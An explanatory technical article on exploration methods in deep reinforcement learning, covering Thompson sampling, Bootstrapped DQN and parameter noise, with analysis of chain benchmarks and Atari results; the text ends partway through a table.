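# Parameter noise, dropout and bootstrapped ensembles as exploration methods for deep reinforcement learning

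## Exploration in deep reinforcement learning, and what makes it deep

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent acts, observes the result and adjusts its estimates of how good each action is, so its own choices determine the data it learns from. If it always takes the action it currently rates highest, it may never find out that another action is better. Exploration is whatever makes the agent try other actions.

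The most common way to explore is to act at random now and then. Parameter noise, dropout and bootstrapped ensembles instead put the randomness in the neural network that rates the actions. Parameter noise perturbs the network's weights. Dropout sampling switches off random units while the agent chooses an action. A bootstrapped ensemble consists of several estimators trained side by side, and the agent picks one at random to follow. Whether these methods improve on random actions depends largely on whether their randomness can keep the agent moving in one direction for many steps.

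### Q-values and the deep Q-network

At each step the agent observes a state, such as the pixels on a game screen, and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for somewhat less. The Bellman equation ties the Q-values of neighbouring states together: the value of action a in state s equals the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. Q-learning turns the equation into an update, which the agent applies after each step with a small learning rate α:

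Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The deep Q-network, or DQN, computes Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) explains that two additions keep its training stable. A replay buffer stores past steps, and the network trains on random samples from it rather than only on the latest step. A target network, a copy of the main network refreshed only at intervals, supplies the Q(s′, a′) term so that the training target does not shift with every update.

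The Bellman update propagates value backwards. When an agent first finds a reward, the update raises the Q-value of the step that led to it, later updates raise the Q-value of the step before that, and so on towards the start. Until the agent finds a reward, the updates have no reward to propagate.

### Random actions and sampled beliefs

DQN usually explores by epsilon-greedy, taking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. The baseline agent for Atari video games in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) follows a typical schedule, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) still describes DQN as using basic epsilon-greedy exploration. Boltzmann exploration, a close relative, gives every action some probability and gives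 more to those with higher Q-values.

Epsilon-greedy does not take into account how much the agent knows about each action. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a bandit, where actions give immediate rewards and have no later consequences. Each of three actions gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent has tried action 1 a thousand times and received 600 rewards, action 2 a thousand times for 400, and action 3 only five times for 2. A purely greedy agent will stay with action 1 more or less forever. Epsilon-greedy explores the other two equally often, even though the data have almost ruled out action 2 and action 3 might well be the best. The more actions the data have almost ruled out, the more trials it wastes.

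Actions 2 and 3 differ in epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. Randomness in the environment does not shrink. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. With more tosses, a reasonable belief about the coin's bias narrows around one half, but the next toss remains just as unpredictable. They use the example to criticize "distributional" reinforcement learning, a popular technique that learns the distribution of the returns an agent observes. For the coin, that distribution settles on two spikes at 0 and 1, which describes the tosses correctly but doesn't help the agent decide whether to toss again.

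Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating effort in clinical trials, uses epistemic uncertainty to choose actions. The agent draws one plausible model from its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. In the three-action example, it draws a payout rate for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. If it began by regarding all payout rates as equally likely, then after 2 rewards in 5 trials its belief about action 3 is a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 4. About 18% of that distribution lies above 0.6, which is roughly the payout rate of the well-tested action 1. The agent therefore takes action 1 with probability 0.82, action 3 with probability 0.18 and action 2 almost never. These are also the probabilities, given the data, that each action is the best. As trials of action 3 accumulate, the distribution narrows and exploration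 fades without a preset schedule.

### The chain

Poor exploration wastes trials in a bandit problem, but it can fail altogether when actions have delayed consequences. The standard demonstration is a chain of N states, which Osband and colleagues used in 2016 to test Bootstrapped DQN. The agent starts every episode in state 2, next to the left end, and can move left or right. State 1 gives a reward of 0.001 per step and state N gives 1. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, so an agent that goes straight to the right end collects a total of 10. On a chain of 20 states, an agent that settles at the left end collects about 0.03. Osband and colleagues counted the task as solved after 100 episodes with the optimal total, and stopped unsolved runs after 2,000 episodes.

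Walking straight to the end is enough to find the reward, but an agent that moves left or right at random mostly stays near the start. If it must move right on all ten steps of an episode to reach the reward, its chance of success is 1 in 1,024. With twenty steps, the chance is about 1 in a million. Each extra step doubles the expected number of episodes needed to reach the reward.

Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) proved in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that this also applies to epsilon-greedy on a stricter version of the chain. The agent starts at the left end, only the right end gives a reward, and the episode has exactly as many steps as the walk requires. Until the agent first reaches the right end, every observed reward is zero, so every estimated value stays at zero, all actions tie, and even the greedy choice is a coin flip. Moves to the right also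 fail with probability 1/N, which for long chains cuts the chance of success to about 37% of the coin-flip figure. The expected number of episodes before the first success is at least 2^(N−1) − 1. Boltzmann exploration does no better, and the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with always acting optimally, grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The proof concerns value estimates that are linear in some set of features. A neural network starts with small arbitrary preferences instead of exact ties, but these don't indicate where the reward is.

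In the version with N + 9 steps, the agent can make a few wrong moves, which improves its odds, but they remain poor. For any shallow strategy, Osband and colleagues give 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes as a conservative lower bound on the expected time to solve the task. The bound passes the 2,000-episode limit at N = 22 and exceeds half a million at N = 30. The reward of 0.001 at the left end makes the task even harder. Once the agent has found it, the greedy action is to move left, and with two actions and ε at 0.1 the agent moves right on only one step in twenty. The probability of ten such moves in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for an agent that chooses each move at random.

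Random actions can be enough in some environments, since DQN learned many Atari games with no other form of exploration. The Bootstrapped DQN paper plausibly attributes this to the small rewards in many of those games, which are always part of an optimal policy. An agent that follows the nearest reward is therefore already on its way to the larger ones. On the chain, the nearest reward leads away from the large one. The paper adds that random actions would also be hopeless in an Atari game that gave a small immediate reward for dying.

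### One draw per episode or one per step

Epsilon-greedy exploration is a form of per-state exploration, also called dithering, in which the agent makes its random choice independently at each step. In deep exploration, the agent follows one consistent plan over many steps to reach something informative far away. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an intermediate category, myopic exploration, in which the agent seeks information but considers only what its next step will reveal.

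A seven-state chain from the Bootstrapped DQN paper shows why an agent that seeks information must also plan several steps ahead. The agent starts in the middle and has three steps. It knows how its moves work and that the left end gives a small reward, but not what reward the right end gives. One step from the middle reveals nothing new, so a myopic explorer has no reason to go right and collects the small reward on the left in every episode. To learn about the right end, the agent has to value information three steps away and keep moving right until it gets there.

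Thompson sampling can supply this persistence, but only if the agent keeps acting on the same sample. Suppose an agent on a long chain has two equally likely beliefs, that the reward lies to the right or that it lies to the left, and that the odds stay even until it has seen the right end. If it samples one belief at the start of each episode and acts on it throughout, it walks all the way to the right end in half of its episodes on average. The expected wait is therefore two episodes, regardless of the chain's length. If the agent instead samples a belief at every step, it is equally likely to move left or right each time. It then needs an unbroken run of moves to the right, and the chance of reaching an end N moves away falls back to 2^−N.

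| Moves to the right end | Chance per episode, one draw per episode | Chance per episode, new draw every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 50 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion |

Both agents have the same beliefs, and at any single step both move right with probability one half. The entire gap between them comes from how their choices are correlated across steps. So an agent with a good representation of uncertainty can still fail to explore deeply if its resampling interval, the time for which it keeps one random draw, is too short.

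Russo and colleagues ran a symmetrical form of this comparison, in which the agent starts in the middle of a chain and the reward is equally likely to be at either end. An agent that draws once per episode needs only one episode, because reaching either end reveals which one has the reward. If it draws at every step instead, it moves at random until it happens to reach an end, which takes on the order of 2^N episodes. They call this case extreme, since the agent knows everything except what is at the ends and so learns nothing along the way. When they gave the agent vague beliefs about every transition and reward, they found drawing at each step "not as hopeless". It still did worse than drawing once per episode, and the difference grew with the size of the problem.

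The two-episode wait is also a best case, because it assumes the agent knows which action moves it right. Osband and colleagues removed that knowledge in Deep Sea, a grid with a single rewarded path. An agent that makes one draw per episode needs up to about 2N episodes there, because about half of its episodes head the right way and it learns at least one more move of the path in each of those. The time is now linear in N instead of constant, but still far less than 2^N.

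### Four questions for any method

Exact Thompson sampling in a problem with many steps requires the agent to maintain a probability distribution over possible environments, draw one, and solve it fully. This is practical with a small table of states but not with a large neural network. Weight noise, dropout and ensembles are substitutes for a draw from the agent's beliefs that require less computation. Four questions help judge how good a substitute each one is.

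A method may randomise single weights, whole units, or the choice among separately trained estimators. On the chain, a draw is useful only if it gives "right" a higher Q-value than "left" in every state along the way. A method can produce widely varying Q-values and still hardly ever produce such a draw.

Exploration methods differ in how long they keep each random draw. Plappert and colleagues point out that action noise makes an agent behave differently each time it returns to the same state, even within one episode. An agent that instead perturbs its weights only once, at the start of the episode, takes the same action each time it returns to a state during that episode. Methods that redraw the noise at every step lose this consistency, even if they randomise the same weights.

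In Thompson sampling, the spread of the posterior shrinks with data, which is why the agent eventually stops choosing action 2. A substitute for Thompson sampling can easily lose this property. Osband and colleagues proved that training with a fixed dropout rate yields the same distribution of networks whether each observation appears in the data once or many times. An agent that relies on that distribution cannot use the number of trials to tell a well-tested action from a barely tested one.

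Before an agent finds its first reward, it has seen only zeros, which it can fit perfectly by predicting zero everywhere. If every network it might sample does so, their predictions no longer differ and the agent is back to choosing actions at random. Something other than the observed rewards has to make unvisited states look worth exploring. One option is deliberate optimism, as in the method of Störck and colleagues, which pulls the Q-values of randomly chosen states towards a baseline. If the baseline is at or above the highest achievable value, unvisited states look better than familiar ones. Randomised networks have no such baseline, so their incentive to explore has to come from how they are initialised or from an added component.

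## Bootstrapped DQN: one ensemble member per episode

Bootstrapped DQN (Osband et al., 2016) trains several Q-value estimators in parallel. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one at random and uses it to choose actions until the episode ends. It explores because the estimators differ, as they start from different random weights and can train on different parts of the agent's experience. The method is named after the bootstrap, a statistical technique that measures uncertainty by resampling data.

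### The statistical bootstrap

Ideally, a statistician would measure an estimate's uncertainty by collecting many new data sets and seeing how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron developed, uses resamples of the existing data set instead. The statistician draws n observations at random, with replacement, from the original n and recomputes the estimate. Some observations appear several times in a resample, and about 37% don't appear at all. The spread of the estimates over many resamples indicates how uncertain the original estimate is.

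A single resample can also replace the draw in Thompson sampling. In the three-action bandit of Russo and colleagues, action 1 had succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials and action 3 in two of five. An agent that resamples each action's record and takes the action with the highest resampled average picks action 3 about 20% of the time, close to the 18% under exact Thompson sampling. But a resample contains only outcomes that have already occurred. If all five trials of action 3 had failed, every resample would average zero and the agent would never try the action again. Exact Thompson sampling would still pick it about once in 240 decisions.

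To bootstrap a neural network, one trains a separate copy on each resample of the data. Osband and colleagues tried this on 20 noisy data points with a gap in the middle of their range. They trained 50 networks, each on its own resample and from its own random starting weights, and judged the spread of the predictions a reasonable measure of uncertainty. They report that resampling was essential to this result.

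### Heads, masks and the draw

A reinforcement learning agent collects data one step at a time, so Bootstrapped DQN selects which of its K estimators train on each new step rather than resampling a finished data set. It does this with a mask, a list of K numbers, one for each estimator. In the simplest version, each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and an estimator trains only on the steps for which its entry is 1. If p is 0.5, each estimator trains on a different random half of the data; setting p to 1 gives an ordinary ensemble, in which every estimator trains on all of it. Drawing each entry from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 matches the textbook bootstrap most closely, because the number of times an observation appears in a resample of a large data set roughly follows that distribution.

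The estimators can be K separate networks or K heads that branch off a shared trunk of lower layers. Sharing the trunk saves a great deal of computation but makes the heads more alike.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one head k, with equal probability for each.
2. At every step until the episode ends, it takes the action with the highest Q-value according to head k.
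3. It draws a mask for the new step and stores both in the replay buffer.
4. At intervals, it samples stored steps and updates every head whose mask entry is 1.

In their experiments, Osband and colleagues drew one mask per episode instead of one per step, so each head trained on either all of an episode or none of it. A head can learn from episodes in which another head chose the actions, because the Q-learning update works with steps from any source.

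For a stored step from state s to s′ with action a and reward r, head k moves its estimate Q_k(s, a) towards the target

y_k = r + γ Q_k⁻(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_k(s′, ·)

Here Q_k⁻ is the target network of head k, an older copy of that head alone. Choosing a* with the current head and valuing it with the older copy, a refinement called double DQN, counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate action values. The essential feature for exploration is that each head learns only from its own estimates of later states, as the subscript k on every term indicates.

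### How one head's optimism travels back to the start

Suppose the agent on the chain has reached state 8 several times but has never moved right from there. The agent has no data on that move, so each head's estimate of its Q-value depends on how the head's network generalises. Say one head estimates 0.5 and nine others estimate values near zero.

The replay buffer contains steps from state 7 to state 8 with a reward of zero. When the optimistic head trains on them, its target for moving right from state 7 is γ times 0.5. Later updates carry the value to state 6, then to state 5, and so on back to the start. With γ at 0.99, the head's estimate for moving right from state 2 becomes about 0.47. Staying at the left end of a 20-state chain yields at most about 0.03 per episode, so the next time the agent draws this head, it goes straight to state 8 and makes the untried move. If that move leads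 to nothing of value, training lowers the estimate. If the head also has a high estimate for state 9, the agent continues.

If the ten heads shared a target that averaged their values, the value at state 8 would shrink to 0.05 before it propagated back to state 7. All ten heads would also train on the same target, so their estimates for state 7 would soon converge and it would no longer matter which head the agent drew.

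Osband and colleagues stress that the agent only needs some head to overrate an untried action at the edge of what it has visited, and that no head has to start out with the correct action in every state, which would be exponentially unlikely on a long chain. They expect the time until some head overrates such an action to grow only gradually with distance, even with few heads.

*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) includes a theorem that shows why the estimates within one draw have to be linked in this way. Suppose an agent draws all its Q-values once per episode, each independently, from symmetric distributions with the same centre for every action in a state. Each action then has at most a one-half chance of having the highest value in its state, because the distributions are symmetric. These chances multiply because the draws are independent, so the agent carries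 out a given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2^−L. That is no better than acting at random, however wide the distributions are. Drawing once per episode therefore produces deep exploration only if a high value in a distant state raises the values of the actions that lead there, a link that separate targets create inside each head.

### The chain and the two ablations

Osband and colleagues ran every agent on the chain for 2,000 episodes at each length, with three random seeds, and compared the median time to learn with their exponential lower bound for shallow exploration. The heads shared no layers in this experiment. Only Bootstrapped DQN scaled well to long chains.

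Two of the agents that Bootstrapped DQN beat were ablations that kept its architecture and its training rule for the heads but chose actions differently. Thompson DQN draws a new head at every step instead of every episode, and Ensemble DQN takes the action that most heads rate highest. Osband and colleagues call both, along with epsilon-greedy DQN, "totally ineffective" at deep exploration.

The same ensemble can explore very differently depending on how the agent uses its heads to choose actions. Suppose ten moves to the right separate the agent from unexplored states, and one head in ten values right above left all the way while the other nine favor left. An agent that picks a head at random for each whole episode reaches the unexplored states in ten episodes on average. If it picks a new head at every step, its chance of reaching them in a given episode is 1 in 10 billion. If it follows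 the majority vote, it never reaches them, because nine of the ten heads favor left in every state.

Thompson DQN provides the more direct evidence on deep exploration because it differs from Bootstrapped DQN only in how often it resamples a head. Its heads can disagree just as much, so its failure shows that disagreement produces deep exploration only if the agent keeps to one head for long enough. Ensemble DQN fails for a different reason. Its vote gives consistent choices from one step to the next but discards minority estimates, and on the chain the estimate that leads somewhere new is usually in the minority. Three seeds per chain length is a small sample, but the effect being tested is exponential and all the shallow agents failed.

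Osband and colleagues also tried a noisier chain, with 15-step episodes, where a move right succeeds only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. Over 2,000 episodes and ten seeds, Bootstrapped DQN had about the same regret as exact Thompson sampling, so its exploration did not depend on the environment being predictable. The exact method had the advantage of a table of the states, while Bootstrapped DQN had to learn from the network's inputs.

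### Does the chain make exploration too easy?

On the original chain, the same action is correct in every state. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) argues that this makes the task easier than the exponential bound suggests, because a neural network generalises across states. If its initial weights happen to favour "right" in one state, they will probably favour it in most others. In tests on a chain of this kind, even epsilon-greedy succeeded, although methods based on uncertainty did better, especially on longer chains.

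Janz and colleagues proved this point for a different algorithm, Bayesian DQN, which puts a probability distribution on the last layer of a single network. In their task, one action is correct throughout. If the hidden layer has d units and positive activations, random draws from the initial distribution solve the task in a median of at most −1/log₂(1 − 2^−d) episodes. This bound does not depend on the task's length. With one hidden unit, it is a single episode, and the network doesn't need to distinguish between states. They concluded that such tasks generally make poor exploration benchmarks, and their examples include the 2016 chain and the version that Plappert and colleagues used.

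If the network generalises across states, a head that prefers "right" everywhere from the start is not exponentially unlikely, so success on the chain doesn't prove that optimistic value estimates propagated back step by step. The comparison between resampling intervals still holds, because Thompson DQN and Ensemble DQN failed on the same chain with the same kind of network, even though they could have benefited from the same generalisation.

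The chain's state encoding may also have helped. Osband and colleagues used a "thermometer" encoding, in which N inputs switch on one after another as the agent moves right. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed a related problem in River Swim, where the agent must swim against the current to reach the large reward. With standard random weights and ReLU activation, larger inputs tended to produce larger Q-values. The larger inputs usually lie upstream, which made ensemble methods "look artificially good", so Wahab and colleagues reversed the inputs to remove the advantage. The thermometer encoding could have a similar effect, since more inputs are on towards the right end of the chain. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Bootstrapped DQN still learned the task with eight of ten seeds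 when Osband and colleagues tried an encoding that switches on exactly one input per state.

A fairer test scrambles the actions so that the correct one differs from state to state. Janz and colleagues did this in a tree-shaped task where the agent must make L correct moves in a row and a single mistake ends the episode. Bootstrapped DQN solved large trees, while two methods based on a single Bayesian network did no better than random actions. Bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation as the method Janz and colleagues proposed, because it had to train a whole ensemble. The Bootstrapped DQN they tested also included random prior networks, the fixed, untrained networks that Osband and colleagues added to the ensemble members in 2018. The result supports drawing one member per episode, but it doesn't show that the 2016 version would have solved large trees.

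*Provable and Practical* (2023) reran the original chain at lengths of 25, 50, 75 and 100, with 20 seeds each, and found that Bootstrapped DQN's performance dropped quickly as the chain grew. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, which at length 100 is about 917 episodes, less than half of what Osband and colleagues allowed. But a competing method that adds noise to the weight updates kept its performance high within the same budget. Bootstrapped DQN's learning time may grow slowly compared with 2^N and still grow too fast for a practical budget.

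### Atari

Osband and colleagues then trained Bootstrapped DQN on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames each. They used ten heads on a shared trunk of convolutional layers, which process the screen image. In a trial on Breakout, more heads had led to faster learning, but a small number gave most of the benefit. Training with ten heads took less than 20% longer than training DQN.

Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, but its best scores were similar to DQN's. In the published table, Bootstrapped DQN has the higher peak score in 24 games, double DQN has the higher peak in 24 others, and they tie in Pong. Results were mixed in the games thought to need deep exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN never found any reward in 200 million frames, Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but didn't learn properly from the experience.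 Its best score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human player. In Frostbite, it reached the second level much faster than DQN, but its performance then collapsed.

The faster learning may not be due to deep exploration alone. The listed training setup also includes epsilon-greedy actions, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps. For evaluation, the agent followed a majority vote of its heads, which often scored higher than any single head, so some of the measured gain could come from voting.

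All ten heads send gradients into the shared trunk, which in effect raises its learning rate. In some games this made the agent settle early on a poor policy, so Osband and colleagues divided the gradients by the number of heads for the main results. They also compared both variants on a normalised measure of the reward collected over the first 20 million frames, averaged over 14 games. DQN scored 0.35, while Bootstrapped DQN scored 0.41 with the division and 0.62 without it. The division changes how fast the trunk learns but not how heads are drawn, so most of the early advantage over DQN on this measure depended on a setting that has little to do with exploration.

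In *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison between drawing a head and taking a vote, this time on Atari. They trained each agent on the 49 games for 40 million frames, with ten heads and two runs per game, and recorded the best average score over 100 consecutive episodes. Voting scored higher than Bootstrapped DQN in 41 games, lower in seven and the same in one. Double DQN, which has no ensemble, scored higher than Bootstrapped DQN in 30 games.

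This reverses the result on the chain, where voting failed completely. The two findings are compatible if most Atari games need little deep exploration. Where small rewards lead towards larger ones, the agent gains more from choosing well at each step than from following a minority estimate. Voting cancels some of the errors of individual heads, while an agent that has drawn a weak head must follow it for a whole episode. The measure probably also favours voting, since those weak episodes lower the average. Bootstrapped DQN had the best score in only one game in the whole comparison, Venture, which is one of the five that Chen and colleagues class as having sparse rewards.

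Wahab and colleagues reran Bootstrapped DQN on six Atari games in 2026, again with ten heads but with random priors added. They compared it with three methods that give a bonus for uncertain or unfamiliar actions. Bootstrapped DQN took longer than the others to reach the same scores in Breakout and Pong, and it levelled off early in Qbert and Gravitar. Wahab and colleagues suggest it was slower because the agent acts on a randomly drawn head, so every head has to become good before the agent plays consistently well. With three runs per game and no ablation, this explanation remains a guess, but it is consistent with the advantage of voting that Chen and colleagues found.

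### Masks that made no difference

The masks implement the bootstrap, but they were unnecessary on Atari. Osband and colleagues varied p, the probability that a head trains on a given episode, and found that every value performed similarly and beat DQN. They chose p = 1 for the main Atari experiments because smaller values require more training passes for each head to learn the same amount. Bootstrapped DQN also explored effectively on the chain with p = 1.

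The ten heads in the Atari results thus learned from identical data, and Osband and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a traditional bootstrap. They call the finding strange, because resampling had been essential in their regression test, and offer several explanations. The heads start from different random weights, so they can generalise differently even when they agree on every observed step. Each head also has its own target network, so two heads can have different training targets for the same step, whereas all networks in the regression test fitted the same fixed targets. Atari games are deterministic, so the outcomes contain no noise that resampling could reveal. And because DQN needs so many frames to learn, heads with p at 0.5 would probably end up with nearly the same information anyway.

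Osband and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but their results show that the heads can be usefully diverse in these environments without different data. That leaves the initial weights as the source of diversity and the separate targets as a way to preserve or amplify it. Full sharing also means that each head learns mostly from actions that other heads chose, which can itself be harmful.

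The random initial weights therefore act as the agent's prior, its beliefs before it has any data. Nobody designed this prior to represent uncertainty, and training can erase it. Osband and colleagues warned that relying on initialisation "will not work in all situations" and suggested adding artificial data to keep the heads' estimates different. One danger is an environment where every observed reward is zero. Vashishtha (2026) explains in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* that the heads' estimates then tend to align even in states the agent has never visited. Random prior networks address this by giving each head a component that training cannot change.

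Wahab and colleagues compared Bootstrapped DQN with a single DQN that had one random prior network, in effect an ensemble with only one member to sample. The comparison helps show how much the ensemble itself contributes when such a prior is in place. After tuning both methods on four classic exploration tasks, they found that the single network failed in Deep Sea but was competitive in River Swim, a sparse-reward version of Mountain Car (where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill) and Puddle World (where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding puddles that carry a penalty).

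## Gaussian noise on the policy's weights

Parameter noise produces varied behaviour from a single network, whereas Bootstrapped DQN trains several estimators. At the start of an episode, the agent copies the network, adds a random number to each weight and follows the altered copy until the episode ends. Plappert and colleagues adapted this technique to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. It needs less computation than an ensemble, and the agent behaves consistently over many steps because it keeps the same noise for the whole episode. However, consistent behaviour does not guarantee informative exploration.

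### One offset for each state

Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber had already tried the idea on small policies in *State-Dependent Exploration for Policy Gradient Methods* (2008). Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly to increase the total reward of an episode. The paper's opening example is a robot that has to leave a labyrinth, drives straight ahead by default and gets feedback only at the end. If it adds fresh noise to its steering at every step, it may sometimes get out, but it can't determine which random changes helped. If it instead follows one random rule throughout the episode, such as veering slightly left at walls, it can credit a success to that rule.

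Their method computes the action u in state x as

u = f(x; θ) + g(x; θ̂)

Here f is the policy and g is an exploration function. The agent draws g's parameters θ̂ from a normal distribution at the start of the episode and holds them fixed, so g adds the same offset every time the agent returns to a state. If both functions are linear, with weight matrices Θ and Θ̂, the action is Θx + Θ̂x = (Θ + Θ̂)x, which is the original policy with noise added to its weights.

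To isolate the effect of the resampling interval, Rückstieß and colleagues ran the same algorithm with noise drawn once per episode and with noise drawn at every step. The agent had to move a number x towards zero and received a penalty of x² at each step. With 5-step episodes, it converged after 3,350 episodes when it drew once per episode and after 9,450 when it drew at every step. With 60-step episodes, it converged after 500 and 8,050 episodes, respectively. When the agent drew at every step, longer episodes gave it more data but also more noise to disentangle.

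They then had a simulated robot hand learn to catch a falling ball. State-dependent exploration, with one noise draw per episode, learned a near-optimal catch in 68 of 100 runs, compared with 7 of 100 for ordinary action noise. With a more advanced way of estimating the gradient, it still found some kind of catch in 93% of runs, but it often lost the skill again and ended with slightly fewer near-optimal catches than action noise. Both tasks gave a reward at every step, so these results show that persistent noise makes it easier to learn from an episode, but they give little evidence on whether it helps an agent reach a distant reward.

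### Acting with a perturbed copy

One of the neural networks in the 2008 experiments had 18 adjustable parameters, while a deep network can have millions. Plappert and colleagues used the following procedure with DQN.

1. At the start of an episode, the agent adds Gaussian noise to the current weights θ to get a perturbed copy, θ̃ = θ + N(0, σ²I). Every weight receives independent noise with the same standard deviation σ.
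2. The agent acts with θ̃ until the episode ends and stores each step in the replay buffer.
3. It trains the clean weights θ on steps from the buffer.
4. It discards θ̃ and draws a new copy for the next episode.

The same procedure works for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. DDPG has an actor network that outputs an action and a critic network that estimates that action's Q-value. Both algorithms can learn from actions that a different policy chose, so the unperturbed network can train on the perturbed network's experience.

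The perturbed copy of the policy stays fixed during the episode, so its action depends only on the state. With action noise, even noise that changes slowly, the action also depends on when the agent visits the state.

Unlike a head in Bootstrapped DQN, however, the perturbed copy is never trained. When a head overrates an untried action, its own training targets raise its value estimates for the earlier steps that lead to that action. A perturbed copy may also happen to favour a distant untried action, but nothing raises its estimates for the steps that lead there. At the end of the episode, the agent discards the copy and keeps only the data.

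Deep networks also need layer normalisation for the noise to work well. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each weight changes a unit's input by a random amount with standard deviation σ times the Euclidean norm of the activations feeding into it. The same σ can therefore disrupt a layer with large inputs but barely affect one with small inputs. Layer normalisation rescales the activations within each layer to a common range, so the agent can use one σ throughout the network.

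### Scaling the noise by its effect on actions

It is still hard to choose σ by hand. The right value depends on the network's architecture and changes during training as the weights become more sensitive. Plappert and colleagues therefore chose a target for the change in behaviour and let the agent adjust σ to meet it. At intervals, the agent measures the distance d between the clean and perturbed policies and compares it with a threshold δ:

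σ ← 1.01 σ if d ≤ δ

σ ← σ / 1.01 if d > δ

For DDPG, d is the root-mean-square difference between the two networks' actions over a batch of states from the replay buffer. Suppose δ is 0.2, σ is 0.1, and the batch contains two states. The clean network outputs 0.50 and −0.20, and the perturbed one outputs 0.62 and −0.36. The differences are 0.12 and 0.16, so d = √((0.0144 + 0.0256)/2) ≈ 0.14. This is below δ, so σ rises to 0.101. If the next two values of d are 0.19 and 0.21, σ rises to about 0.102 and then falls back to 0.101. At this rate, σ takes about 70 increases in a row to double.

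With δ at 0.2, the perturbation changes actions by about as much as ordinary action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which makes the two comparable. DQN needs a different distance because a perturbation can change Q-values without changing behaviour, for example by adding the same constant to all of them. The agent converts the clean and perturbed outputs into probabilities over actions and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. To match epsilon-greedy exploration with |A| actions, Plappert and colleagues set

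δ = −ln(1 − ε + ε/|A|)

With four actions and ε at 0.1, δ is about 0.078.

This scaling rule is still in use. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) applies it to both the high-level and low-level actor networks of a navigation system. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) cites earlier work showing that parameter noise is more sensitive to its scale than action noise is. In its own experiments on mean field control, the steering of very large populations, carefully tuned parameter noise performed comparably to action noise on standard problems and converged faster on certain problems that depend on the control rule itself.

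### Atari and the separate policy head

For Atari, Plappert and colleagues added a second head to DQN and perturbed that instead of the Q-values. The new head branches off after the convolutional layers, outputs a probability for each action, and is trained to reproduce the greedy choice of the Q-value head. The noise affects only the new head's fully connected layers. They found that this changed behaviour more meaningfully, since the head represents a policy explicitly. A plausible reason is that Q-values also encode how much reward lies ahead, which does not affect how the actions rank. The agent still took a random action on 1% of steps to avoid getting stuck.

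They trained on 21 games for 40 million frames each, with three seeds. They compared parameter noise with epsilon-greedy exploration on both an ordinary DQN and a two-headed one, the latter to rule out the extra head as the cause of any improvement. Learning usually started sooner with parameter noise, which did especially well in games that require consistent behaviour, such as Enduro, a racing game, and Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road.

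The final scores, measured with exploration switched off, are less favourable to parameter noise. It has the higher median in eight games, epsilon-greedy in 11, and they tie in two, although several of the 11 differences are only a few per cent. Parameter noise still clearly leads in Enduro, with 1,672.5 points against 1,094, and in Frostbite, with 1,310 against 250. In Freeway the scores are nearly equal, at 31.5 and 32. The learning curves show scores with exploration on, so some of parameter noise's apparent advantage there may come from random actions lowering epsilon-greedy's scores.

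Both methods scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Bootstrapped DQN had reached the first key in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million frames, half as many as both methods were trained on. Evolution strategies, which also perturb weights but learn only from each episode's total reward, scored 760 in Venture after a billion frames. Parameter noise matched or beat evolution strategies in 15 of the 21 games with one twenty-fifth of the data.

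### Continuous control and sparse rewards

The clearest result on ordinary control tasks came from HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. With every other form of exploration, DDPG soon settled on flipping onto its back and wriggling forward. With parameter noise, it started the same way but then found a better way to move. Parameter noise far outperformed Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a form of action noise in which each value stays close to the previous one. On most of the other tasks, even DDPG without noise learned well, because the rewards guided it at every step.

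Plappert and colleagues then ran DDPG on five tasks that gave no reward until the agent had made substantial progress, with five seeds each.

| Task | When the agent receives a reward | Result with DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDoublePendulum | It gets the pendulum upright | Solved even without noise |
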